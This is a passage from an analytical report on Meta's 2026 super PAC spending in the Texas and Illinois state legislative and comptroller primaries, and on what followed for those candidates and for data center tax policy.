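Hancock was far behind before Meta spent anything on him. In a University of Houston poll from the second half of January, Huffines had 33%, Craddick 21% and Hancock 13%, with 29% undecided. Hancock had been in the job for seven months, but his support had barely grown since the previous August, when another poll put him at 10%.

The Tribune found this notable, since the appointment let him campaign almost as an incumbent. He could point to having launched the voucher program, ended preferences for businesses owned by women and minorities, and offered grants to sheriffs who worked with federal immigration officers. Still, it was "a hard sell," possibly because his rivals were promising much the same things. It may also have helped Huffines that he had a longer history of attacking the state's leadership from the right, which a candidate appointed by the governor could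 not easily do.

Huffines had already run a statewide campaign, in 2022, and could pay for most of this one himself. These advantages explain his win more convincingly than what he told Texas Scorecard, that Texans were ready for stronger oversight of government spending, because Hancock and Craddick also promised to go after waste. Trump's endorsement probably helped him win over undecided voters and avoid a runoff, but it came too late to explain why he was already leading.

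The Tribune's report on the defeat mentions neither Meta nor AI, and there is no sign that Huffines made an issue of the company's support for his opponent. The ads had been running for less than two weeks when voting ended, and the candidates and the governor were spending far more on the race.

### Why Meta backed him

Meta has not said why it chose Hancock, and Waltens noted that it had not publicly set out its legislative priorities in Texas either.

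Meta put its largest sum behind Hancock, who was third in the polls, so it wanted more than a good relationship with the next comptroller. A company with only that aim would have backed Huffines, or stayed out and congratulated the winner. Meta either preferred Hancock to the other candidates or wanted something from his supporters.

Hancock's office already administered the tax exemption that Meta's data centers depend on, so the company knew how he ran it and might have wanted him to continue. Huffines, who promised to shake up the agency, was less predictable. Hancock's goodwill could also be useful to Meta even if he lost, because the winner would not take office until January 2027.

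Meta may instead have been trying to help Abbott. The governor had promoted Texas as a home for the AI industry and had announced a large Google investment the year before. Technology executives were already donating to his campaign. Lee counted at least $1.6 million from them in 2025, including $1 million from Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who sits on Tesla's board. Texas sets no limit on what an individual may give. Meta spent half a million dollars on Abbott's candidate in a race where Abbott was spending heavily and losing, so he was likely to notice the help.

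Either of these motives would have led Meta to do what it did, so it is hard to tell from the outside which one it had. It could easily have had both.

### Three seats in the Senate

Meta spent $520,000 on three candidates for the state Senate, none of them a sitting senator.

Trent Ashby, a state representative from Lufkin, ran for an East Texas seat that Robert Nichols was giving up. He beat Rhonda Ward, his only Republican opponent, with 62% of the vote, according to TX Roundtable (2026), a site that follows Texas elections. The Examiner's *Examiner-endorsed candidates win races* gives the count across the district's 18 counties as 71,784 to 43,381.

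Ward's background is this race's closest link to data centers. She was a member of the state Republican Party's executive committee when she announced her candidacy in June 2025. In February 2026, two weeks before Meta's ads for Ashby, that committee unanimously adopted its resolution on new data centers. Ward may have left by then, and there is no evidence that she campaigned on the subject. Still, if Meta was worried about the part of the party that wanted to slow construction, it made sense to spend on a contest between an experienced legislator and a party activist.

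David Cook, a state representative from Mansfield, won the nomination for District 22. The district includes Hood County, where commissioners voted twice in February against a pause on new data centers. The county was one of the places where the issue was most heated, which gives Meta a plausible reason to care about the seat but is little evidence of Cook's own position. Cook also had the endorsement of Texas Values Action, a socially conservative group.

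Meta's support for Cook also shows that it was not simply following the House leadership. Cook had run for speaker in January 2025 with the backing of the party's hardline wing, and lost to Dustin Burrows. Meta's committee also supported several House members whom Burrows had since made committee chairs.

Brett Ligon, the district attorney of Montgomery County, north of Houston, was the only one of the twelve who had never held a state office. The Chronicle described him as running to replace Senator Mayes Middleton of Galveston, but this appears to be a mistake, because Ligon was running in District 4 and Dennis Paul was the Republican candidate for Middleton's seat. Unlike Ashby and Cook, Ligon had no legislative voting record for Meta to judge. The company must have relied on other information, such as his public statements, his reputation or private conversations, and it has not said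 which.

Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also put money into the Texas Senate races, giving $500,000 to the Texas Senate Leadership Fund, a committee that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had launched. Lee reported that the fund spent $50,000 on each of two Senate candidates, plus $373,000 on ads, polling and other costs that its filing did not assign to any candidate. Meta spent at least $150,000 on each of its three Senate candidates. Patrick presides over the Senate and has great influence over which bills reach a vote, so helping to elect Republican senators could also please him.

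In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill to ban minors from social media, but it died in the Senate. The bill was probably the session's most threatening proposal for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The three Senate candidates Meta backed would, if elected, make up almost a tenth of the chamber, and two of them were members of the House that passed the bill. Those two members' votes on it would be better evidence of their views on children's online safety than anything in the advertising.

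### Eight House members who were likely to win

The House incumbents were a much safer choice. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the morning after the primary that nearly every legislator seeking reelection was on course to win, a big change from 2024, when party infighting cost many House Republicans their seats. AI was not a main issue in the most expensive House primaries of 2026, which were about legalizing casinos, limits on lawsuits and the old quarrel between the party's establishment and its hardliners.

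Teach the Vote's *2026 Texas primary runoff results* (2026), from a teachers' association that tracks Texas elections, reports that only four House members had lost renomination by the end of the May runoffs, none of them on Meta's list. It lists 24 members who had retired or lost, which implies that about 130 of the 150 ran again and 126 of those, or 97%, won renomination. Eight incumbents picked at random would therefore have had a good chance of all winning.

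Votes on the main technology laws do little to explain why the super PAC chose these eight members. All eight, like Ashby and Cook, were in the House in 2025, when Texas passed its AI law and an app store law of the kind that Meta promotes, with age checks and parental consent. Both laws had broad support, so a vote for either would not have distinguished these members from most of their colleagues.

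Committee posts fit the choice of candidates better, but only for some of them. In the 2025 session, Morgan Meyer chaired Ways and Means, the House tax committee, where a bill to repeal the data center exemption would normally go. That makes him the House member with the most obvious importance to Meta. Cody Harris chaired Natural Resources, which deals with water, another of the main complaints about data centers. Cole Hefner chaired the committee on homeland security and public safety, and Lacey Hull chaired the one on human services, which both have little to do with data centers or sales tax.

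The amounts don't match the members' committee positions, however. Meyer, the tax committee chairman, got $29,000. That was less than Hefner, the homeland security chairman, and about the same as Kerwin and Curry, both in their first full terms. If Meta had been paying for influence over tax law in particular, it would probably have spent more on Meyer than on Hefner. The amounts may depend more on how strong each member's opponent was, or on the price of advertising in the district.

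Meta publishes the criteria that its federal political action committee uses to choose candidates, but not criteria for state candidates. The federal criteria include agreement with the company's views, Meta's presence in the district, and whether the candidate could work on policies relevant to Meta. If Meta had applied the local presence criterion in Texas, it would have chosen a different set of candidates, because none of the eleven legislative districts contains its data centers in Fort Worth, Temple or El Paso.

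Meta lists the Texas House's Innovation and Technology Caucus among the organizations it worked with in 2025, so its lobbyists probably already knew some of these members. Texas Values Action also endorsed Hefner, Kerwin and Harris Davila, presumably for reasons unrelated to data centers.

Neither Waltens nor Lee links any of the eleven legislative candidates to a particular position on AI or data centers. All eleven were Republicans with good chances of sitting in the next Legislature, and all but Ligon were already in the House. That is consistent with two accounts of political spending that experts gave the Tribune, although both experts were talking about AI groups and Congress. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought such groups look for "kindred spirits" who already agree with them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice said politicians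 notice who spends money on their behalf, and others may become afraid of angering an industry that could spend again.

Roberts's account best fits the open Senate seats, where Meta could help decide which kind of Republican won. Vandewalker's makes more sense for the House members who were very likely to win anyway. By spending an average of $27,000 on each, Meta could make itself known to eight people who would probably vote on data centers in 2027, whether or not its ads affected their primaries.

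## The Illinois Democratic primary, February and March 2026

On March 17, 2026, two weeks after the Texas primary, Illinois Democrats chose their nominees for the state legislature. Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic committee, supported four candidates for the Illinois House, all in the Chicago area. Paul Kendrick won. Adam Braun and Aja Kearney lost races for open seats, and Jaime Andrade lost the seat he had held since 2013.

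| District | Candidate | Seat | Meta, to March 3 | Meta, to March 13 | DraftKings, to March 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Paul Kendrick | Open | $142,000 | $230,000 | None reported | Won with 47.8% |
| 13th | Adam Braun | Open | $106,000 | $172,000 | $468,000 | Lost to Demi Palecek |
| 34th | Aja Kearney | Open | $49,000 | $49,000 to $116,000 | $291,000 | Lost to Cleopatra Cowley, 59% to 41% |
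| 40th | Jaime Andrade | Incumbent | $43,000 | $43,000 to $110,000 | $364,000 | Lost to Miguel Alvelo Rivera, 55.7% to 44.3% |

### How much went to each candidate

The early March amounts come from Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an unsigned summary on an investment site. It would be a weak source alone, but its four amounts add up to the "nearly $340,000" that the Chicago Tribune reported that week, in a passage that Wirepoints (2026) reproduced, and its figure for Braun matches the Tribune's. The committee spent the money on mailers and digital advertising.

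The best later figures come from Capitol Fax. By the afternoon of March 13, Meta's committee had reported spending $561,000, including $230,000 for Kendrick and $172,000 for Braun. That leaves $159,000 for Kearney and Andrade together. The ranges in the table are based on that total and what the committee had already spent for each by March 3. If the split between the two stayed the same, the committee spent about $85,000 for Kearney and about $74,000 for Andrade.

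The split hardly changed during the campaign. Kendrick's share of the money was 42% in early March and 41% ten days later, and Braun's was 31% both times. The committee seems to have set its allocation at the start and kept to it, regardless of what it learned about each race.

The March 13 total was about $221,000 higher than the early March total. The committee reported another independent expenditure of $13,799 on March 31, two weeks after the vote, according to a list of state filings on the site Illinois Election Data. No candidate is listed for it.

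The Illinois total was at least $575,000. ProPublica lists $694,332 for the quarter, and the difference of about $119,000 could be overhead, late spending on the Illinois races or preparation for other states.

### A record year for outside money

Outside spending on Illinois state races rose suddenly in 2026. Capitol Fax counted $5.5 million in independent expenditures, including those in the comptroller's race, and Meta accounted for about a tenth of the total. Two years earlier, all groups together had spent only a little over $500,000 on legislative primaries, less than Meta alone spent on four candidates in 2026.

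The largest spender was DraftKings, the online sports betting company, which opposes the state's high taxes on betting. Its committee, American Future, spent $2.6 million on ten legislative races. It backed three of Meta's four candidates and spent $1.12 million on their races, more than three times what Meta spent.

DraftKings was still sending negative mail in the last days before the primary, but Meta had pledged to stay positive, according to Capitol Fax. In the 13th and 40th Districts, Meta therefore praised one candidate while DraftKings attacked one of that candidate's opponents. The AI and cryptocurrency money that Brown (2026) described in the same week's congressional primaries was separate from both companies' spending.

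### Paul Kendrick in the 12th District

The 12th District covers the area around Lincoln Park, on Chicago's North Side. Its representative, Margaret Croke, gave up the seat to run for comptroller. Kendrick had worked in the Obama White House and on Governor JB Pritzker's campaign staff, according to The Illinoize's *Legislative Primary Results*.

According to Ballotpedia's *Paul Kendrick*, Kendrick won easily with 8,027 of 16,784 votes (47.8%), ahead of Litcy Kurisinkal with 23.3%, Karim Lakhani with 16.6% and Mac LeBuhn with 12.3%.

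Meta's $230,000 came to $13.70 per vote cast in the race. In Texas, it spent $1.68 per voter on Trent Ashby, a successful state Senate candidate, and 24 cents per voter on Kelly Hancock. Most of the difference arises because far fewer people vote in a Democratic primary for one Illinois House seat than in a Republican primary for a Texas Senate seat. Still, a voter in the 12th District was likely to see much more of Meta's advertising than a voter anywhere in Texas.

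Capitol Fax reported no outside money in this race from DraftKings or anyone else except Meta. That makes Kendrick the best guide to what Meta looked for in a candidate when it chose one on its own. He was well connected, with endorsements from Croke, state senator Sara Feigenholtz, several aldermen, the Cook County treasurer and the representative of a neighboring district. In Ballotpedia's candidate survey, he put crime, the cost of living and resistance to the federal government first. He also named schools, transportation, the state's finances, reproductive freedom and immigrant rights as policy areas he cared about, but not AI, data centers or social media.

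Kendrick had also organized his neighbors against Donald Trump through a local branch of Indivisible, a progressive activist network. For two weeks, Meta ran ads for him and for a dozen Texas Republicans at the same time. Its spending in these races matched its statement that party would not matter.

### Adam Braun in the 13th District

The 13th District, around Uptown on the North Side, was open because Hoan Huynh was running for Congress. Braun was one of five Democrats on the ballot. He had been a deputy attorney general of Illinois, and Capitol Fax describes him as DraftKings' former lobbyist at the statehouse.

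Braun is the hardest of the four to explain as an ally of Meta. The Tribune reported that he did not know why the company was supporting him and that its money would not influence his beliefs (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s morning briefing*). He said he supported strong regulation of AI, and he had worked with Attorney General Kwame Raoul to sue Meta for targeting children.

In August 2026 Raoul announced a multistate settlement with Meta over child safety on Instagram and Facebook, worth up to $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta had spent $172,000 to help a candidate who, by his own account, had worked on the state's case against it. The company may have thought a former government lawyer and corporate lobbyist would at least listen, or it may have cared more about who his opponents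 were. It may also have known less about him than they did.

Demi Palecek, one of those opponents, attacked Braun over both companies' money. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling Interests* reported that her campaign issued a press release saying DraftKings and a "MAGA billionaire", Mark Zuckerberg, were trying to sway the race. The campaign also pointed out that Braun had registered as a lobbyist with the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe in January 2025, and that the firm's clients included DraftKings and other betting companies. Palecek said she took no money from corporate PACs. The release named both Zuckerberg and Meta as funders of Making Our Tomorrow, but state records list only Meta.

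Braun's campaign did not immediately respond to the release. In his comments to the Tribune, he answered the charge about Meta reasonably well by saying he had helped sue the company, which was now backing him. His lobbying was harder to defend, and DraftKings was spending almost three times as much on the race as Meta.

Palecek won with 41.9% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Adam Braun*. The Illinoize called her win "a bit of a surprise". She was a National Guard member who had become known for saying she would refuse orders if the Guard deployed in Illinois. James O'Brien, the well-funded rival whom DraftKings attacked, got about 28%. Ballotpedia lists Braun fourth, apparently in order of votes, which would mean he got at most about 15%. Meta and DraftKings together spent $640,000 on the race, or at least $175 for each of Braun's votes if he finished fourth.

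### Aja Kearney in the 34th District

The 34th District runs from the South Side of Chicago along the Indiana line to the Kankakee area. Representative Nick Smith did not seek reelection, and two Democrats competed to replace him. Cleopatra Cowley beat Kearney 59% to 41%.

Cowley became an advocate against gun violence after her daughter, Hadiya Pendleton, was killed in a shooting on the South Side in 2013. *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026), a summary of the results by the lobbying firm Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies, mentions the killing in its account of the race but does not mention Meta or DraftKings.

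DraftKings spent $291,000 to support Kearney, at least two and a half times as much as Meta did. There is less public evidence of why Meta chose her than there is for the other three candidates. She had no legislative record, and coverage of the race does not connect her with technology policy.

### Jaime Andrade in the 40th District

Andrade's race was the most expensive of the four. His district stretches across the North and Northwest Sides of Chicago, from the edge of Lincoln Park and Bucktown toward Albany Park. Alvelo Rivera, his only opponent, led the Latino Union of Chicago, a workers' organization.

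Olander reported in the Chicago Tribune in late February, in *Illinois Democrats are trying desperately to tie their opponents to ICE*, that Andrade had started the year with almost $147,000 and had since received tens of thousands of dollars' worth of help from the state Democratic Party and the House Democrats' campaign arm. DraftKings was spending at least $85,000 on him and Meta more than $22,000. Alvelo Rivera had started with less than $32,000, but the Chicago Teachers Union's PAC had since given him more than $72,000 and the Illinois Federation of Teachers $30,000.

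By March 13, DraftKings had spent $364,000 on the race. Common Ground Collective, a committee fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, had spent another $346,000. The committee attacked Alvelo Rivera for missing a couple of elections and for criticizing the Democratic Party. Meta provided between 6% and 13% of the three groups' combined spending.

Immigration was the most prominent issue. Andrade's own campaign sent mailers claiming that Alvelo Rivera stood with politicians who wanted to expand ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The claim was based on donations to Congresswoman Delia Ramirez, who supported Alvelo Rivera. Two of her donors, both California Democrats, had voted in 2024 for a resolution that included more money for parts of ICE. Ramirez had voted against the resolution and wanted to abolish the agency. Alvelo Rivera called the mailers "defamation and lies,"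 and the Democratic state senator for Andrade's district also criticized them.

No one has reported that Meta was involved in those mailers, but they show that the contest had little to do with the subjects Meta cares about. Andrade lost by more than 11 points.

### The $100,000 rule

Illinois has an unusual rule that lifts its limits on contributions to candidates when outside spending on a race is high enough, and Meta's money was enough to trigger it. Normally a candidate's committee may accept no more than $5,000 from an individual, $10,000 from a corporation or union and $50,000 from a PAC in each election cycle. The State Board of Elections raises those amounts with inflation every two years.

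The Illinois General Assembly's *Limitations on campaign contributions* sets out the procedure:

1. A person or committee, or several of them combined, spends more than $100,000 for or against one candidate in a legislative race. For statewide offices the threshold is $250,000.
2. The board has two business days to post a notice on its website and to inform every candidate for that office.
3. Once the notice is up, all the candidates for the office may accept contributions of any size, including the candidate whom the outsiders were helping.

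A candidate who puts more than $100,000 of their own or their immediate family's money into a legislative campaign also lifts the contribution limits for every candidate in the race.

By March 3, Meta had spent $142,000 on Kendrick, enough to pass the threshold on its own. No other outside group reported comparable spending in the race, so Meta's spending lifted the contribution limits unless a candidate's own money had already done so. If the board met its deadline, this happened a little under two weeks before the primary.

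Meta's $106,000 in spending on Braun was also just over the $100,000 threshold on March 3, but DraftKings was spending much more on him, so the two companies' combined spending had almost certainly crossed it earlier. In the 40th District, neither company had reached $100,000 by late February, but their reported spending on Andrade totaled at least $107,000. DraftKings alone spent far more than the threshold on Kearney. The limits should therefore have been lifted in all four races, but Meta appears to have triggered this by itself only in Kendrick's.

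The idea is to let candidates respond to outside money by raising more themselves. In the 40th District, it could have helped Alvelo Rivera. Two campaigns reported contributions of exactly $7,300 on March 31, which suggests that inflation had raised the individual limit from $5,000 to that amount. The same increase would put the limit for a PAC at about $73,000, so the teachers' union had probably given Alvelo Rivera nearly the maximum. Spending by DraftKings and Meta for his opponent, Andrade, would have allowed the union to give him more.

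But the limits come off for the favored candidate too. Huppert (2019), in a law journal note, examined whether the law was "backfiring" by letting candidates with rich supporters raise even more from them. NPR Illinois' *Donation Limits Lifted In Some Illinois House Contests* (2018) reported that limits had come off in several House races by early 2018. In an earlier primary, a committee spent more than $100,000 against House Speaker Michael Madigan and for his challenger, which allowed Madigan, one of the best-connected fundraisers in the state, to collect unlimited sums, according to Illinois Election Data.

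As the law reads, the rule also lifts the limit on corporate contributions. Once Making Our Tomorrow had spent enough on Kendrick to trigger the rule, Meta itself could have given his campaign any amount, though nothing suggests that it did.

### What opponents made of Meta's support

Like Palecek, other opponents objected to Meta's involvement, telling the Tribune they worried that the candidates Meta supported would go along with the company's interests once elected. The candidates the newspaper reached denied this. Some of the opponents who complained also disagreed with Meta on policy. They had enthusiastically supported higher taxes on digital advertising or efforts to slow the spread of data centers.

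Transformer found that some candidates publicly tried to distance themselves from the technology companies. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told the publication that the Illinois results would make candidates think twice about accepting such support. But candidates do not get to accept or refuse independent spending. Nobody could legally have arranged Meta's mailers with Braun, and he had no money to send back. He could only say that he disagreed with the company, which he did.

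In a February poll of Illinois voters, 59% of Democrats wanted more regulation of the major technology companies, which helps explain why opponents thought the subject was worth raising in a Democratic primary. Impact Research conducted the poll, and two groups that campaign for AI safety laws paid for it, so the exact number deserves some caution.

Meta drew less criticism in the 40th District. United Working Families, a progressive group that had endorsed Alvelo Rivera, condemned the money from "AIPAC, AI, and crypto lobbies" in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) and attacked Sacks by name. On AI, it singled out Think Big, the committee active in the congressional races, and did not mention Meta.

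### Why Meta chose these four

Meta has never explained its choices in Illinois. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, had promised support for candidates who embraced AI development, but these four did not fit that description well. None had a notable record on AI, though three had never been legislators and so had little opportunity to build one. Braun's support for strong regulation is direct evidence against the idea that Meta was recruiting allies on AI.

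The dates and the pattern of spending both cast doubt on the theory, which advocates gave Transformer, that Meta wanted votes on Governor Pritzker's proposals.

As of early March, Andrade, the only sitting legislator in the group, had received the least money from Meta. He got at most a fifth of the total, and the rest went to open seats, much as in Texas. If Meta had wanted votes that spring, he should have been its priority. He would also stay in office until January 2027 whether he won or lost the primary, so the company did not need him to win to have his vote on the budget.

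Four members also could not have decided much, because Democrats held 78 of the 118 House seats and the governorship. Transformer's version of the theory referred to votes in the state Senate, where Meta had supported no candidates. Kendrick, who received the most support, had worked for Pritzker's campaign and would have been an odd choice if Meta wanted someone to vote against him.

The theory is more plausible if Meta was thinking long term. The three newcomers, if elected, could have spent many years voting on bills about data centers, advertising taxes and children's use of social media. Meta needed them only to be less hostile than their opponents. Some of those opponents favored policies that would cost Meta money, which is the best evidence in the record that its financial interests influenced the selection. Those interests would also explain the choice of Braun, who had sued Meta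 but might still have looked preferable to rivals who wanted to tax it. However, the Tribune's report, as quoted, does not specify which opponents held which views.

DraftKings, a betting company that wanted lower gambling taxes, and Meta, which had no stake in gambling, both supported Braun, Kearney and Andrade. The candidates' views on AI are unlikely to explain this overlap. Both companies may have been looking for Democrats who seemed comfortable with business, or they may have taken advice from the same people in Springfield, the state capital. Competitive primaries are also scarce, so two companies looking for somewhere to spend would sometimes choose the same ones.

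Meta may also have had sitting legislators in mind. Capitol Fax observed before the vote that legislators hate having primary opponents, and that they could come to fear them if a billionaire or an interest group might back one. Some in Springfield wondered whether the 2026 spending was only a test and whether Meta and DraftKings would later target incumbents, though the outside groups that Capitol Fax tracked had not attacked any up to then. If Meta wanted to show the other members of the House what it could do, its choice of four candidates mattered less, although it presumably wanted more than one of them to win.

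## What happened to the money, the candidates and the laws, April to December 2026

Meta took back $25 million of its election money in the summer of 2026. In November, Texas Democrats won the governorship, the comptroller's office and the state House, so several Republicans whose goodwill Meta might have wanted were about to lose their power over data centers and taxes. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker had already paused new state tax incentives for data centers in June, through an order that didn't need a vote from legislators.

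### The refunds

The New York Times reported the refunds on October 16, less than three weeks before the general election. According to Anastasakos, who summarized the story the next day, ATEP made two payments to Meta, in July and August, and META California made one in August.

| Committee | Received from Meta | Refunded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
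| META California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

ATEP returned almost half of its money and the California committee returned about a seventh, so Meta mostly cut back outside California. The California committee also spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions. Any fuller explanation is conjecture.

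Meta may have budgeted too much. Its two party committees had spent only about $2 million by the end of March, a twelfth of what the company later took back. But a committee can usually save unspent money for the next election, so a surplus alone doesn't explain why Meta wanted it back.

The company may also have decided that AI money was starting to hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Anastasakos notes that Greg Brockman of OpenAI reportedly canceled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the AI industry's network in the congressional races. That would fit a wider retreat, though Meta and Brockman may have had different reasons.

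Or Meta may have come to rely more on Washington. In September, Mark Zuckerberg signed President Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact in which technology companies promised to police themselves. The Washington Post reported in October that Meta had given $5 million toward Trump's new White House ballroom. But the refunds came before the accord, and a voluntary pact does not stop states from passing their own AI laws.

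Whatever the reason, Meta can reverse the decision and put the $25 million back at any time.

### What was left for Texas and Illinois

The refunds did not come from the two committees active in Texas and Illinois. At the end of March, Forge the Future Project still had about $1.4 million and Making Our Tomorrow about $2.1 million, enough to pay for both primary campaigns again.

Meta's super PACs don't seem to have spent much of their money in Texas and Illinois between April and late June 2026. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put Meta's combined spending in the two states at $1.9 million through June 22, slightly less than the committees told the IRS they had spent by March 31. This is weak evidence, because a tracker can count only spending that committees have already reported, and some Texas committees report just twice a year.

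Any fall campaign would appear in the state reports for the second half of the year. Lee reported in April that observers expected one, at least from the technology industry as a whole. But neither committee had to spend its leftover money in Texas or Illinois.

### The comptroller race

Sarah Eckhardt, a Democratic state senator, beat Don Huffines in the Texas comptroller race on November 3. She will be the first Democrat in decades to oversee the state's tax collections and revenue forecasts (Serrano, 2026, *Sarah Eckhardt defeats Don Huffines to become Texas comptroller*). Democrats last held the office in 1999 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Democrat Sarah Eckhardt flips Texas comptroller seat*).

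Meta had spent $495,000 trying to keep Huffines from winning the Republican nomination. Huffines beat Meta's candidate for the nomination but lost the general election.

Huffines was already comptroller by then. Kelly Hancock had left early, which ended any hope Meta had of a friendly comptroller until January 2027.

Eckhardt, who complained about "corporate tax breaks" during the campaign, will administer the data center sales tax exemption. The audit of Meta's Temple site is due soon after she takes office.

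Eckhardt and Huffines clashed over the handover three weeks after the election. Eckhardt said she had not received documents and briefings she had asked for, and Huffines replied that the briefings were coming, according to Serrano's *Eckhardt, Huffines clash over Texas comptroller transition* (2026).

### The legislative candidates in November

Ten of the Texas legislative candidates Meta backed had won their primaries, and they then faced the worst election for Texas Republicans in a generation. Voters ousted Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick. Downey (2026) reported in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* that Democrats were on course to hold 83 of the 150 House seats, up from 62. Republicans had controlled the House since 2003.

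Few people had expected this. The month before, the head of the House Democrats' campaign arm had predicted a gain of five to eight seats, though she called that a conservative estimate. When Meta spent all of its known Texas money on Republicans in February, it assumed, like almost everyone else, that they would run the state.

Cody Harris, one of the eight House members Meta supported, will return to the House. In December, House Republicans elected him caucus treasurer, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas House Republicans pick their leaders for new Democrat-led era* (2026), which reprinted a Texas Tribune report.

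The certified returns for each district would show how the other seven did, but the statewide totals allow only a rough estimate. Republicans lost a net 21 of their 88 seats, or about one in four. Of seven Republican seats picked at random, excluding Harris's, the party would have lost one or two on average, and the chance of it holding all seven would have been about 13%.

Meta's seven candidates were not a random sample. Morgan Meyer represents part of Dallas, and Janie Lopez represents part of the lower Rio Grande Valley, near the Mexican border. Democrats flipped Dallas suburbs and border counties on election night, according to *Five major takeaways from Texas’ 2026 midterm election results* (Ardary and Kite, 2026), so Meyer and Lopez were probably at greater risk of losing than a member from rural East Texas such as Cole Hefner.

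Any of the eight who won will have less power than before. Four of them, including Meyer and Harris, chaired committees in the 2025 session. The next speaker is almost certain to be Senfronia Thompson, a Democrat who has served in the House for 54 years. Eight Republicans have publicly promised to vote for her. Others may join them in the hope of chairing a committee, according to The Gilmer Mirror, although members are supposed to support the Republican nominee, Shelby Slawson, under the caucus rules.

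Republicans kept the Senate, where Meta had backed three candidates. Trent Ashby and David Cook advanced to the November election, while Brett Ligon ran in the May special election. Any of them who won will sit in the majority, so Meta's spending on them kept more of its potential value than the smaller sum it spent on House members.

Paul Kendrick was the only one of Meta's four Illinois candidates to reach the general election. Democrats dominate his district around Lincoln Park, which made him the heavy favorite once he won the primary.

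Other AI groups also did badly with Republicans on election night. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that the groups' largest general election bet failed in that state. Public First, which wants stronger AI rules, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but that is a partisan reading. Many Texas Republicans without AI money also lost, and a national swing against the party would have hurt AI-backed Republicans whatever voters thought about AI.

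### The Illinois pause

Pritzker had asked legislators in February to make data centers pay more for electricity. The legislators stalled, and on June 5 he ordered a pause in state tax incentives for data centers, as Roy (2026) reported in *Illinois joins Ohio in ordering pause on data center tax credits*. Ohio's Republican governor had done the same two days earlier while a committee studied the economic effects.

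The pause covers only new agreements. Companies that signed before July 1 keep their incentives, and others can still ask local governments for tax relief. Illinois gave almost $1 billion in these incentives between 2020 and 2024.

The strongest public objection came from organized labor, which usually supports Illinois Democrats. Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, argued that the projects would move to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, on the same electrical grid. It said Illinois would then lose the construction jobs without lowering anyone's bills. Ohio's pause weakens that argument a little, but the projects could still move to Indiana or Kentucky.

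Pritzker's use of an order also bears on the theory that Meta was buying votes against his plans. A friendly House majority could have helped Meta resist the plan for higher electricity rates, which did stall, but it could not have stopped the governor from issuing an order. There is also no evidence that Jaime Andrade, the only sitting legislator Meta had backed in Illinois, played a decisive part in blocking the electricity plan.

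Pritzker intended to bring up electricity rates again in the legislature's veto session in mid-November. His order dealt only with incentives. The social media fee, the limits on algorithms for minors and the three AI bills all needed legislation, so the pause does not show what happened to them.

### Texas before the 2027 session

In March the leaders of the two Texas chambers put data centers on the list of subjects for committees to study during the year. Lee reported that farmers, rural landowners and others had been complaining about the centers. Patrick was more specific than House Speaker Dustin Burrows about what he wanted.

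Patrick told the conservative activist Luke Macias that Texas could not be the "wild, wild West". He said he was "all in for AI and cryptos", but not if they raised electricity rates for homes and businesses. His support came with a demand that data centers supply their own power, which would have been expensive for Meta. A company that has to build or buy its own generation loses one of the main attractions of Texas, a large grid with fairly cheap electricity.

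By the summer, Texas's tax exemption for data centers was also facing criticism. In April, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) found that it would soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country. In July, legislators questioned whether it still benefited the state. When the legislature created the exemption in 2013, it expected to give up at most $14 million over a two-year budget, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026). The projection for 2028 and 2029 is more than $3 billion.

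The election then removed both leaders who had set this agenda. Burrows will no longer be speaker, and Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat who beat Patrick, will preside over the Senate. Downey reported that Senate Republicans were expected to consider new rules limiting her powers. If they adopt them, individual Republican senators, possibly including some whom Meta helped in the primaries, could gain influence over which bills reach a vote.

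Meta's exemption looks less secure than it did in February, though repeal is far from certain. Democrats are considering ending corporate subsidies as part of their tax plans, according to The Texas Tribune's *State Government* page. Republican Senator Joan Huffman had already raised the idea of repeal. A bill would have to pass a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, and some people in both parties might now want one.

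The change of control in the House matters particularly for taxes. The Texas Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start there, and a repeal of the exemption probably counts as one. The new speaker will also decide who runs the tax committee that Meyer chaired, so Meyer's goodwill may be less useful to Meta than it was in February, even if he kept his seat.

Business groups have started arguing for data centers. Texans for Economic Liberty, which promotes digital infrastructure and free markets, commissioned a study from the consulting firm TXP. According to Trapnell's *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028*, TXP estimates that data centers already operating will pay $2.3 billion in local property taxes in 2027, and that projects under construction will raise the annual total to $5.1 billion in 2028. About three quarters of the 2027 money would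 go to public schools.

Those figures are not directly comparable with the cost of the exemption, because the state gives up the sales tax while cities, counties and school districts collect the property tax. Adding the two together also assumes that the data centers would not be in Texas without the exemption. Some would have come anyway for the land and the power, and those already built can't easily leave. The study is more useful as an estimate of what local governments now stand to receive, and as a sign of the argument Meta and others are likely to make in 2027.

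Meta's own sites only partly fit the argument, because they get local property tax discounts. An industry lobbyist would probably point to El Paso, where the schools still collect the full tax.

### The child safety settlements

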